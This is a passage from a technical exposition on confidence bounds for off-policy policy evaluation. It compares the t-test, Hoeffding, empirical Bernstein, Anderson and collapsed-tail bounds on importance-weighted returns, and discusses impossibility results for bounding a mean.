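| 5 or more | 0.4% | 2.5 or more | 0.66 or more | 4.34 or more |

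The action is absent from 37% of samples, and in those samples the upper bound is 0, which is wrong. A hospital that tolerates an expected harm of 0.1 would therefore deploy this policy 37% of the time, although the policy harms half of its patients. As in the engine-replacement example, a smaller δ would not help.

If the same score measured benefit, the hospital would use the lower bound. That bound exceeds the true value of 0.5 only when the action occurs five or more times, so its error rate is about 0.4%. But the bound is useless in 92% of samples, because it is at or below 0.

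Replacing the estimated standard error with the true one, 0.5, would reverse the pattern here too. The upper bound would never be wrong, because even a sample without the action would give an upper bound of 0.82. The lower bound would be wrong whenever the action occurred three or more times, which happens in 8% of samples.

Hall's formula correctly predicts that the upper bound is wrong more often than the lower bound, but its error rates are inaccurate. The skewness is 31.6, so to first order the error rates are −6% for the lower bound and 16% for the upper. Including the terms of order $1/n$ changes them to about 3.5% and 26%, compared with actual rates of 0.4% and 37%. This example violates the condition that the values not be evenly spaced, because each occurrence of the action adds the same amount to the mean. The error rate therefore jumps as the sample grows. With 2,600 trajectories,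 the upper bound is wrong only if the action is absent, which happens 7% of the time. With 2,700, it is also wrong if the action occurs once, and the error rate is 25%.

When the action is absent, Hoeffding's inequality, a concentration inequality that uses only the sample mean and the range, gives an upper bound of about 19 on harm. This bound is valid but useless, because harm cannot exceed 1.

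### Turning harm into benefit before weighting

The analyst can get a far better bound from the same data by scoring each trajectory as 1 minus its harm before weighting. The harmful action then scores 0, so its weight of 500 no longer matters. The harmless action scores 1 and has a weight of 0.5/0.999, or 0.5005, so the largest possible weighted value falls from 500 to 0.5005. If the harmful action is absent from the data, the sample average is 0.5005 and Hoeffding's lower bound on the expected weighted score is 0.481. The upper bound on expected harm is therefore 0.519, which is valid and very close to the true value.

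The improvement comes from using the fact that the weights have a mean of 1. Write $H$ for the harm and $\bar w$ for the average weight in the sample. Then

$$1 - \frac1n\sum_i w_i(1-H_i) = \frac1n\sum_i w_iH_i + (1-\bar w).$$

The first term on the right is the original estimate of harm. The second is 1 minus the sample's average weight. When the harmful action is absent from the sample, the average weight is about 0.5, so trajectories that make up half of the evaluation policy's behavior are missing from the data. The original estimate assigns those trajectories no harm. The recoded estimate assigns them the maximum harm, which is correct in this example, so it is almost exact.

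To use the small range, the analyst has to be sure that the rare action never earns a positive score. If it might be harmless, the largest possible value is 500 again. The analyst can avoid this problem by counting every occurrence of the rare action as harm of 1, whatever happened. This can only raise the estimated harm, so the upper bound stays valid, and the analyst needs to know only the two policies.

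After recoding, the t-test still errs 37% of the time, but its bound is wrong by 0.0005 instead of 0.5. When the harmful action is absent, all the scores are equal and the t-test's upper bound on harm is 0.4995, just below the true 0.5.

A constant added to the scores before weighting matters as much as their sign. Because the weights have mean 1, adding a constant to every score raises the expected score by the same constant, which the analyst can subtract afterwards. But it changes each weighted value by the constant times the weight. Scoring each trajectory as 2 minus its harm, for example, brings the large value back:

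| Score before weighting | Weighted value, rare action | Weighted value, common action | t upper bound on harm, action absent | Error rate of that t-bound | Hoeffding upper bound on harm, action absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 500 | 0 | 0 | 37% | 19.4 |
| 1 − harm | 0 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 37% | 0.519 |
| 2 − harm | 500 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.4% | 20.3 |

When the t-test is applied to 2 minus harm, its upper bound on harm becomes conservative, even though the data, the policies and the true harm are unchanged. This bound is rarely useful, because it is at least 0.999 in 92% of samples.

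Recoding as 1 minus harm works so well because the large weight belongs to the harmful action. If the rare action were the harmless one, 1 minus harm would give it a score of 1 and a weighted value of 500. Hoeffding's upper bound on harm would then be about 20, whereas weighting harm directly would give a bound of about 0.52. If the rare action caused harm half the time, both scores would produce values of 500 and neither would give a useful Hoeffding bound. Long trajectories are usually like this last case, because some with very large weights have high returns and others have low ones.

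This is why Thomas's advice to flip first and weight last matters here. The reverse order would subtract each weighted harm from 500. The t-test's upper bound would still be 0 and Hoeffding's would still be about 19, because flipping after weighting doesn't use the average weight. When weighting comes last, the t-test's upper bound on harm is usually cautious, as its lower bound on benefit is.

Recoding also helps if the behavior policy never takes the harmful action. The weighted harm is then 0 in every trajectory, so its average stays at 0 however much data the analyst collects. The recoded scores average 0.5, which again counts the missing half as harm. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that importance sampling underestimates a policy's expected return when some of its actions are missing from the data. A valid lower bound on the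 mean of the importance-weighted returns is therefore still a valid lower bound on the policy's expected return. But recoding depends on correct records of the behavior policy's probabilities. If the log recorded the harmless action's probability as 0.5 instead of 0.999, its weight would be 1, and the recoded estimate of harm would be 0 in a sample without the harmful action.

### How far the claim of conservatism goes

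Thomas writes that the t-test tends to be overly conservative for data with a heavy upper tail, meaning that its lower bound is wrong much less often than δ allows. The claim is about lower bounds on nonnegative returns. The same tail makes the t-test's upper bound on the weighted values wrong more often than δ allows.

Even for lower bounds, the t-test only tends to be conservative, because nonnegative returns can produce weighted values with a long left tail. Suppose the behavior policy takes action A 90% of the time, the evaluation policy always takes it, and every return is 0.5. The importance-weighted return is 0.556 when the action is A and 0 otherwise, so its skewness is −2.7. In a sample of 20, there is a 12% chance that every action is A. All the values are then equal, so the lower bound is 0.556, above the true mean of 0.5. The error rate is therefore 12%, more than twice the allowed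 5%. Thomas and colleagues caution that the tendency to be conservative is "not a real guarantee".

Errors of this kind are usually small because a nonnegative value cannot be far below a small mean. Here the bound is too high by 0.056, and missing low values matter less as the sample grows. Missing high values can matter much more. In the harmful-action example, the upper bound from 1,000 trajectories was often 0, although the policy harmed half of its patients.

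## What do concentration inequalities guarantee, and at what price?

The t-test's lower bound on importance-weighted returns is usually cautious, but no theorem guarantees that it is. A concentration inequality gives a bound that holds with at least the stated confidence at every sample size, if its conditions hold. All four bounds below require independent trajectories and nonnegative values, and two also require a known range $b$.

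Hoeffding's bound uses only the sample mean. Maurer and Pontil's also uses the sample variance, and Anderson's uses every value in the sample. The fourth bound, which Thomas and colleagues designed for off-policy evaluation, lowers the largest values before averaging. All four are lower bounds on benefit, and they also apply to harm if the analyst first recodes the scores.

### Hoeffding's inequality

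For values between 0 and $b$, Hoeffding's lower bound is

$$L = \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With δ = 0.05, the subtracted amount is $1.22\,b/\sqrt n$. The proof shows why $b$ matters so much. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\bar X - \mu \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-\lambda\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\bar X-\mu)}\big].$$

Because the trajectories are independent, the expectation is a product of $n$ factors. Hoeffding showed that the factor for a value confined to an interval of length $b$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2b^2/(8n^2)}$, which is the factor for a normal variable with standard deviation $b/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 4n\varepsilon/b^2$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

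The inequality therefore treats every value as if its standard deviation were $b/2$, the largest the range allows. For the 20-step weights with the 0.9 policy, $b/2$ is about 64,000, while the true standard deviation is 141.

The number of trajectories needed for a given width grows with $b^2$. If the analyst could observe returns of the evaluation policy directly, $b$ would be 1, and 600 trajectories would give a bound 0.05 below the sample mean. In the example with a rare action of weight 500, the same width requires 150 million trajectories. The values may come from different distributions, so an analyst can pool data from several behavior policies. If their ranges differ, the average of the squared ranges replaces $b^2$.

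### Adding the sample variance

Bennett's inequality takes advantage of a small variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu \ge \bar X - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The range now appears divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, but the formula needs the true standard deviation σ, which the analyst doesn't know. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solved this by bounding σ as well. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, σ is at most $s + b\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(n-1)}$. Allowing each of the two statements an error rate of δ/2 and combining them gives the empirical Bernstein bound:

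$$L = \bar X - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With δ = 0.05 this is $\bar X - 2.72\,s/\sqrt n - 8.61\,b/(n-1)$. The factor 7/3 in the last term is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the bound on σ. Six sevenths of that term therefore comes from not knowing the variance, and the t-test has no corresponding term.

Empirical Bernstein is better than Hoeffding when the sample is large and the variance is small compared with the range. Below about 50 trajectories, Hoeffding's bound is tighter even if the sample variance is zero. Empirical Bernstein also needs one range that covers every value, which can hurt when the data come from several behavior policies. Thomas gives the example of 100 values, one of which could be as large as 100 while the others cannot exceed 0.1. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 1.2, whereas the range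 term of empirical Bernstein alone is 8.7. (The dissertation prints 0.01 for Hoeffding because its formula divides by $n$ once too often.)

Replacing the mean with a more robust statistic does not remove the bound's dependence on the range. Bubeck and colleagues designed a method for heavy tails that bounds the distance between the true mean and the median of several group means, but their bound requires the true variance. When Thomas replaced it with Maurer and Pontil's upper limit on the variance, the resulting bound again included the range, divided only by $\sqrt n$.

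### Anderson's bound

A lower bound on a nonnegative quantity can do without $b$ altogether. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an importance-weighted return is at most $x$, and let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the sample that is at most $x$. The mean is the area above the first curve, $\mu = \int_0^\infty (1-F(x))\,dx$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far apart the two curves can be, and Pascal Massart found its best constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for δ up to 0.5,

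$$F(x) \le F_n(x) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } x, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Anderson's bound is the smallest mean that this allows. Raising the sample curve by ε everywhere, up to a maximum of 1, and computing the area above it gives

$$L = z_n - \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\min\left\{1,\ \frac in+\varepsilon\right\},$$

where $z_1 \le \dots \le z_n$ are the sorted values and $z_0 = 0$. The formula amounts to something simple: set the largest $\varepsilon n$ values to zero and average the result. (If $\varepsilon n$ is not a whole number, one value loses only part of its weight.) With 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, this removes the largest 387 values.

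At δ = 0.05, the largest observed value always cancels out of the lower bound, so replacing it with a value a million times larger would leave the bound unchanged. The dependence on this value is therefore weaker than Thomas and colleagues suggest when they describe the bound as depending on it instead of on $b$.

This form also shows why Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's. Zeroing a share ε of the sample lowers the average by at most ε times the largest observed value, which is at most $\varepsilon b$, the amount Hoeffding's inequality subtracts. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) prove the corresponding result for upper bounds in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, using $\ln(1/\delta)$ as above. The 2015 papers on off-policy evaluation use $\ln(2/\delta)$, which makes the bound slightly looser than necessary and zeroes 430 values instead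 of 387.

Anderson's bound requires identically distributed values, so a single behavior policy must have generated all the data. It also removes the same share of the sample whether or not the removed values are informative. In the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, the bound discards every trajectory with 18 or more As until the sample exceeds about 37 million trajectories. Those discarded trajectories contribute two thirds of the mean.

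### Collapsing the upper tail

Thomas and colleagues combined the strengths of the last two bounds. Fix a threshold $c$ and replace every value above it by $c$, so that $Y_i = \min\{X_i, c\}$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Since $Y_i$ is never larger than $X_i$, its mean is at most $\mu$.
2. Every $Y_i$ lies between 0 and $c$, so its range is $c$, whatever the range of $X_i$.
3. The empirical Bernstein inequality applied to the $Y_i$ gives a number that is at most $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
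4. Whenever that number is at most $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, it is also at most $\mu$.

Writing $\bar Y$ and $s_Y$ for the mean and standard deviation of the collapsed values, the bound is

$$L = \bar Y - s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The argument does not use $b$. The bound is valid even when the importance-weighted returns have no upper limit or have infinite variance, as with the doses drawn from normal distributions.

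With several behavior policies, each trajectory can have its own threshold $c_i$. The analyst divides each collapsed value by its threshold, applies the empirical Bernstein inequality to the results, which lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the bound by the harmonic mean of the thresholds. This works because all the importance-weighted returns have the same mean.

Collapsing alone works only for lower bounds because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, an upper bound on the collapsed mean may lie below the true mean. To get a valid upper bound, they subtract the largest possible return from each return before weighting. The long tail then lies below zero, so cutting it off can only raise the mean. For returns between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to recoding harm as benefit.

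### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold keeps more of the mean but makes the range and variance terms larger. The table shows this trade-off for the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, where every return is 1 and the true mean is therefore 1. The formula uses the true mean and standard deviation of the collapsed weights here, and bounds from individual samples would scatter around these figures.

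| Threshold $c$ | Mean of collapsed weights | Lower bound, 100,000 trajectories | Lower bound, 1 million trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 1,574 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 14,165 | 0.89 | −0.90 | 0.59 |
| 127,482 (no collapsing) | 1.00 | −11.2 | −0.48 |

The best threshold rises with the amount of data. Thomas also found that it changed with sample size for gamma-distributed data, in samples of 2 to 32,768. A threshold that was too high did the most harm when samples were small. In the mountain-car data, with 100,000 trajectories, the best threshold was around 100.

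Computing the bound at many thresholds and reporting the highest invalidates the guarantee, because this selects whichever threshold makes the particular sample look best. The proof also no longer holds, because the empirical Bernstein inequality requires independent values. If the threshold $c$ depends on the data, the collapsed values depend on one another through $c$.

Thomas and colleagues therefore split the data, using 1/20 of the trajectories to choose the threshold $c$ and the other 19/20 to compute the bound. For each candidate $c$, they take the mean and variance of the collapsed values in the small part, put them into the formula with the sample size of the large part, and pick the $c$ with the highest predicted bound. They also require $c$ to be at least 1, since the expected return cannot exceed 1.

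In the dissertation, Thomas holds back 1/5 of the data to choose the threshold, instead of 1/20, and notes that this wastes at most 20% of the data. Holding back 1/5 increases the variance term by about 12% and the range term by 25%, while holding back 1/20 increases them by about 3% and 5%. Neither work derives the best split, and Thomas and colleagues call their scheme for choosing the threshold ad hoc.

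A badly chosen threshold loosens the bound but never invalidates it, so the small part of the data used to choose the threshold does not have to be representative. With a million trajectories from the 20-step example, there is a 37% chance that none of the 50,000 held back has 19 or 20 As. The analyst would then have no reason to choose a threshold above 1,574. According to the table, this would lower the bound only from about 0.59 to 0.56.

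### Clipping with the same data

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, had already developed a similar method for predicting how changes to an online advertising system would perform. They replace every weight at or above a threshold $R$ with zero, which they call clipping, and apply the empirical Bernstein inequality with $R$ in place of the full range. They set $R$ to the fifth-largest weight in the sample.

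Choosing $R$ from the data being evaluated makes the bound approximate, because the inequality requires a range fixed in advance. Bottou and colleagues call this "a slight abuse" of the theory in a footnote, but report very consistent results in practice. Taking $R$ from separate data would make the bound exact.

Clipping also discards more than collapsing. In a sample of a million trajectories from the 20-step example, the fifth-largest weight is almost always 14,165. Clipping at that weight removes every trajectory with 19 or 20 As, which leaves a mean of 0.61 and a typical lower bound of about 0.43. Collapsing at the same threshold gives a lower bound of 0.59.

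But their method has an advantage for upper bounds. The true weights average 1, so if the clipped weights have expectation $\bar W$, the clipped trajectories account for a share $1-\bar W$ of the evaluation policy's behavior. If returns cannot exceed $M$, these trajectories add at most $M(1-\bar W)$ to the expected return. Bottou and colleagues estimate this quantity separately from the sampling error. More data of the same kind will help if the sampling error is the larger of the two. If $M(1-\bar W)$ is larger, the behavior policy rarely takes the actions the evaluation policy would take, and it is better to change how the data are collected.

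### Mountain car and online advertising

Thomas and colleagues applied the four exact bounds to their 100,000 mountain-car trajectories, whose importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191. As a second comparison, the last column of the table below gives the number of trajectories, calculated from the formulas, that each bound typically needs to reach 0.5 in the 20-step example, where the true mean is 1.

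| Bound | How the range enters | 95% lower bound, mountain car | Trajectories for a lower bound of 0.5, 20-step example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | $b/\sqrt n$ | −5,831,000 | 97 billion |
| Empirical Bernstein | $b/n$ | −129,703 | 3.7 million |
| Anderson | not at all | 0.055 | 190 million |
| Collapsed upper tail | $c/n$ | 0.154 | 390,000 |

The two negative bounds are valid but less informative than the fact that returns cannot be negative. They imply a range of about 1.5 billion, below the 2.5 billion that the paper states, but the ranking would be the same with either figure. Collecting more data would not make the bounds useful in practice, because the range term of empirical Bernstein shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 130 billion trajectories.

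The result for Anderson's bound also shows how heavy the tail is. With the paper's constant, the bound sets the largest 430 values to zero, and the average falls from 0.191 to 0.055. So 0.43% of the trajectories supplied about 71% of the estimate. The collapsed-tail bound keeps part of each of these values, and its range term is only 0.009 with a threshold of 100 and 95,000 trajectories.

Anderson's bound does much better than empirical Bernstein on mountain car but needs about 50 times as much data in the 20-step example. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) finds that Anderson's bound is usually tighter unless the variance is tiny compared with the range and the sample is large enough. The 20-step example meets both conditions once there are millions of trajectories. In mountain car, 100,000 trajectories were far too few given the size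 of the range.

The collapsed-tail figure of 390,000 includes the 1/20 of the data that is set aside, and it assumes that the analyst finds a good threshold. If 1/5 were set aside instead, the figure would be about 460,000.

Thomas and colleagues also tested the bounds on an online advertising simulator trained on real data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. At each of 20 steps, a policy used 31 features of the user to choose between two classes of advertisement, and the return was the number of clicks. The behavior policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the evaluation policy about 0.086, a 12% improvement.

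The collapsed-tail bound needed about 2 million trajectories to certify with 95% confidence that the evaluation policy was better. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22 clicks. At 2 million trajectories the collapsed-tail bound was 0.077, which certified an improvement of less than 1%, although the true improvement was 12%. With 5 million trajectories it rose to 0.0803, which certified about 5%. The paper gives the bound as 0.81, presumably a misprint for 0.081, after the new policy was deployed in the simulator for another million trajectories.

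Most of this data is needed because it comes from another policy, rather than because the bound is exact. If clicks were independent and equally likely at every step, about 33,000 trajectories from the evaluation policy itself would typically be enough for empirical Bernstein to certify the improvement. But collecting them would mean deploying the policy before knowing whether it was safe.

### Protection against every allowed distribution

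An exact bound has to hold for the least favorable distribution that its conditions permit, so it gives a wide interval even when the actual distribution is much more favorable. Bottou and colleagues give this as the reason empirical Bernstein intervals are wider than those from the central limit theorem. For Hoeffding's inequality, the least favorable case is close to a value that is 0 half the time and $b$ the other half. An importance-weighted return with a range of 2.5 billion can't be distributed this way, because its mean would be 1.25 billion and an expected return cannot exceed 1, but Hoeffding's inequality does not use this limit on the mean.

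Some of the looseness of these bounds is unavoidable. Suppose a nonnegative value is known only to be at most $b$, and all $n$ observations are zero. A distribution that gives $b$ with probability just under $3/n$, and 0 otherwise, would produce such a sample more than 5% of the time. Its mean is about $3b/n$, so a valid 95% upper bound on the mean must be at least about that large for this sample. Learned-Miller and Thomas illustrate this with four tosses of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1. All four come up 0 with probability 6.25%, so a 95% upper bound must be at least 0.5 for that sample.

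In the example with weighted harms of 500, the upper bound must be at least 1.5 when a sample of 1,000 does not include the harmful action. Empirical Bernstein gives 4.3, much closer to that limit than Hoeffding's 19.4. But without the recoding, even the best possible bound would be useless in this example.

A lower bound can exceed the true mean when a sample contains more large values than expected. Suppose one value in the sample is large and the rest are zero. The large value might be so rare that only one sample in 20 would contain it, in which case the true mean would be about 5% of the sample mean. A valid 95% lower bound that never falls when more large values appear can therefore be at most about 5% of the sample mean. This large reduction is appropriate when one trajectory supplies the whole estimate.

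The general-purpose bounds discount more heavily than this. If $k$ of the $n$ values equal $b$ and the rest are zero, the number of large values that it takes to get a lower bound above zero is:

- about $1.22\sqrt n$ for Hoeffding and Anderson, which is 39 in a sample of 1,000 and 1,224 in a sample of a million;
- about 22 for empirical Bernstein, and for the collapsed-tail bound with its threshold at $b$, in a sample of any size above a few hundred.

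If the analyst knew that 0 and $b$ were the only possible values, the exact binomial lower bound of Clopper and Pearson would be above zero after a single occurrence of $b$. The other bounds need more occurrences because they must hold for every distribution on the same range, and because their proofs contain some slack.

That slack remains as $n$ grows. The range term of empirical Bernstein becomes negligible, but the bound still subtracts 2.72 estimated standard errors from the sample mean. A normally distributed sample mean exceeds the true mean by that much only 0.33% of the time, so the error rate approaches about one fifteenth of the allowed 5%. At large $n$, the bound needs about 2.7 times as much data as the t-test for the same width. Newer exact bounds, including some built on betting strategies, remove part of this slack.

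## What must be assumed for any bound to be valid?

Each exact bound above depends on something the analyst knows before seeing the data, such as the range of the returns or that they are never negative. Better mathematics can tighten these bounds but can't remove the need for such a condition. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that data alone cannot bound a mean.

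Their result concerns worst-case coverage, an interval's lowest coverage over all the distributions the analyst allows. If these include every distribution with finite variance, any procedure that always reports two finite endpoints has a worst-case coverage of zero at every sample size. Romano and Wolf (2000) point out in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that this remains true if all the higher moments are finite too.

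### A value too rare to appear in the sample

The proof adds a rare, far-away value to an ordinary distribution. Suppose a procedure covers the mean with probability at least $c$ under every distribution. Take any distribution $P$, with mean $m$, and any other number $m'$. Now define a new distribution $G$ that draws from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise gives the single value

$$h = \frac{m' - (1-\varepsilon)m}{\varepsilon},$$

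which makes the mean of $G$ equal to $m'$.

1. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, a sample of $n$ from $G$ does not contain $h$, and it is then simply a sample from $P$.
2. The interval must contain $m'$ with probability at least $c$ when the data come from $G$. So it must contain $m'$ with probability at least $c - [1-(1-\varepsilon)^n]$ when they come from $P$.
3. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the interval contains $m'$ with probability at least $c$ under $P$.
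4. This holds for every $m'$, however large. But the probability that a finite interval contains $m'$ falls to zero as $m'$ grows, so $c$ must be zero.

With 1,000 observations and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, 99.9% of samples do not contain $h$. If $h$ is one billion, it still raises the true mean by 1,000.

### The t-test's worst case

A test is uniformly valid if a single sample size brings its error rate near δ for every distribution under consideration. The central limit theorem does not guarantee this. *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems* (Romano, 2004) shows that the t-test is not uniformly valid for most broad families of distributions, because its worst-case error rate is 100% at every sample size. Even for symmetric distributions on a fixed, bounded range, the worst-case error rate does not converge to δ.

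Canay (2021), in *Uniformity of the t-Test*, gives a simple example with bounded values. Shifted to lie between 0 and 1, they represent a return that is 0 with a small probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. If $p$ is 0.00001, 99% of samples of 1,000 contain only 1s. The t-test's lower bound is then 1, just above the true mean of 0.99999. The test still fails when Canay adds a little random noise to make every observation different, so identical values are not the cause.

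The bound is wrong by only 0.00001 here, but the same kind of failure causes a much larger error when the missing values are large, as in the example of the harmful action.

The t-test becomes uniformly valid in large samples if the analyst rules out extreme tails. According to Canay, it is enough to assume that, for some $k$ above 2, $\mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^k/\sigma^k$ is at most the same constant $M$ for every distribution in the family. With $k=3$, this quantity is the ratio $\rho/\sigma^3$ from the Berry–Esseen theorem. In the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, the ratio is about 728, and it grows by 39% with each additional step, so no single $M$ covers trajectories of every length.

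### Effective sample size

Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, work out what happens between the easy distributions and the impossible ones. They measure how much of the variance comes from values of moderate size. Let $V(q)$ be the share of the variance that comes from values within $\sqrt q$ standard deviations of the mean. Their α (unrelated to the tail index above) is the largest γ for which

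$$V(q) \ge \gamma \quad\text{at the cutoff}\quad q = \frac{\gamma\,n}{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

The cutoff rises with γ, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. Hammouda and colleagues call $n\alpha$ the effective sample size, because α is roughly the share of the sample that helps estimate the variance.

Suppose the analyst knows that α is at least $\alpha_0$, and $n\alpha_0$ is at least some constant times $\log(1/\delta)$. The best valid interval then has a length of order

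$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n\alpha_0}}.$$

The interval is built by splitting the data into blocks. The median of the block averages estimates the mean, and the median of the block variances estimates the variance. The variance estimate may be too small by a factor of about $\alpha_0$, so the interval is widened by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\alpha_0}$.

The definition gives the following values at δ = 0.05 for the weights in the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy. The lengths omit constant factors.

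| Trajectories, $n$ | α | Effective sample size, $n\alpha$ | Order of the best length | Order of the length if α were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00013 | 0.13 | 141 (σ itself) | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 18 | 58 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.024 | 2,400 | 4.9 | 0.77 |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 218,000 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 million | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With a thousand trajectories, the effective sample size here is less than one. Ten times as much data can increase it more than a hundredfold, because a larger sample also raises the cutoff below which a value counts as moderate.

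### Why the data cannot reveal α

The analyst has to supply the limit $\alpha_0$, because no procedure can learn it from the data. Hammouda and colleagues prove this with two populations that differ only in a rare group, which makes up a fraction $\log(1/\delta)/n$ of each. For $n=200$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 1.5%, or about three observations per sample.

With α set to about 0.1 in their construction, 98.5% of the values in both populations come from a normal distribution with mean 0.387 and standard deviation 1. In the hard population, the other 1.5% all equal −25.5, which brings the mean to exactly 0 and accounts for about 90% of the variance. In the easy population, the other 1.5% all equal 0, and the mean is 0.381.

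A sample of 200 has a 4.9% chance of containing nobody from the rare group, in which case the two populations produce the same data. If an interval's error rates in the two populations add up to less than 4.9%, it must sometimes contain both means and so be at least 0.38 long. It must sometimes be that long even when the data come from the easy population, where a 95% t-interval would be only about 0.28 long.

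The rare values belong to the population, so deleting them from a sample because they look like outliers would change the quantity being estimated. The same is true of a trajectory with a huge importance weight.

Hammouda and colleagues simulated mixtures of this kind with α equal to 1, 0.25 and 0.1, and found that the t-interval covered the mean too rarely as α fell. For the hard population above, the t-interval's error rate is about 10% by direct calculation, twice the allowed 5%. Nearly all of these errors occur when the sample contains one rare value or none. The new interval stayed within its allowed error rate at all three values of α, including 0.1, which violates its assumption that α is at least 0.25. This is better than the theorem guarantees. But the researchers had tuned the interval's constants by simulation at α = 1, so the result does not test the constants in the proof.

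The definition of α is also reliable only up to constant factors. Taken literally, it gives a value close to 1 for the hard population, because the rare value, standardized and then squared, is 59.8, just below the highest possible cutoff of 66.8. Lowering the cutoff by a fifth excludes the rare value and gives the intended 0.1.

*Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) contains a similar result for data with missing entries. There, an interval that is valid for all distributions in a finite-variance class cannot become shorter, in order of magnitude, when the tails happen to be light.

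### Nonnegative returns give a lower bound

The mixture in the proof needs a rare value far below the rest to pull the true mean far below a lower bound. Returns that cannot be negative cannot include such a value, and a rare value far above the rest only raises the true mean, which helps a lower bound hold. Zhu and Duchi (2026) therefore note in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that the impossibility result for lower bounds does not apply when the returns have a known lower endpoint.

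A short argument gives such a bound. Pick a candidate value $m$ for the mean and a fixed number $t$ between 0 and 1, and compute

$$E(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - t + t\,\frac{X_i}{m}\right).$$

If the true mean is at most $m$, each factor has an expectation of at most 1. Because the observations are independent, the product also has an expectation of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the product reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The analyst can therefore rule out every $m$ for which the product reaches $1/\delta$, and the smallest remaining $m$ is a valid lower bound on the true mean. The argument uses no range, variance or tail condition. Zhu and Duchi prove that the bound stays valid even if the analyst picks the best $t$ for each $m$ after seeing the data, although the argument above does not allow this choice.

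The lower bound can also be informative when the variance is infinite. Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, constructs a lower bound whose distance from the mean shrinks to zero for nonnegative data with a mean of at most 1. The construction does not require knowing which moments are finite.

Nonnegativity does not help with upper bounds, as Chen (2023) sets out to show in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Expected returns cannot exceed 1, so 1 is always a valid upper bound. But if we choose $h$ in the mixture so that the mean is exactly 1, the same steps show that no better bound is possible without further knowledge. A 95% upper bound valid for all nonnegative values with a mean of at most 1 must be 1 or more in at least 95% of samples, whatever their distribution.

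### A known range gives both bounds

If no value can exceed $b$, a rare value can raise the mean by $\Delta$ only if its probability is at least about $\Delta/b$. A sample much larger than $b/\Delta$ would almost certainly contain it. This is why Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality can give upper bounds as well as lower ones.

When the range is known, an exact interval can become as short as the usual normal-theory interval in large samples. Romano and Wolf construct such an interval and prove that no interval valid for every distribution on that range can be shorter in large samples. The normal-theory interval itself has a worst-case coverage of zero, even for values between 0 and 1. But the comparison of lengths holds for a fixed distribution as $n$ grows, so it helps little in mountain car, where detecting a possible shift of 0.5 in the mean would take billions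 of trajectories.

### A known limit on the variance

An analyst who knows an upper limit $\sigma^2$ on the variance can also bound the mean from both sides. Chebyshev's inequality gives the interval $\bar X \pm \sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$, which becomes very wide when δ is small. Two other methods avoid this by replacing the sample mean with an estimate less sensitive to extreme values.

The median-of-means method, which Hammouda and colleagues credit to Nemirovskii and Yudin (1983), splits the data into $K$ equal blocks and takes the median of their averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average misses the mean by more than $2\sigma\sqrt{K/n}$ with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half the blocks do, which has a probability of at most $e^{-K/8}$. Choosing $K = 8\log(1/\delta)$ gives

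$$|\hat\mu_{\text{MoM}}-\mu| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, apart from rounding.

Olivier Catoni's estimator instead reduces the influence of each large deviation to roughly its logarithm. It is the value $\hat\mu_{\text C}$ that solves $\sum_i \psi\big(\lambda(X_i-\hat\mu_{\text C})\big)=0$, where $\psi(x)=\log(1+x+x^2/2)$ for positive $x$ and $\psi(-x)=-\psi(x)$. With a suitable $\lambda$, which depends on σ, $n$ and δ,

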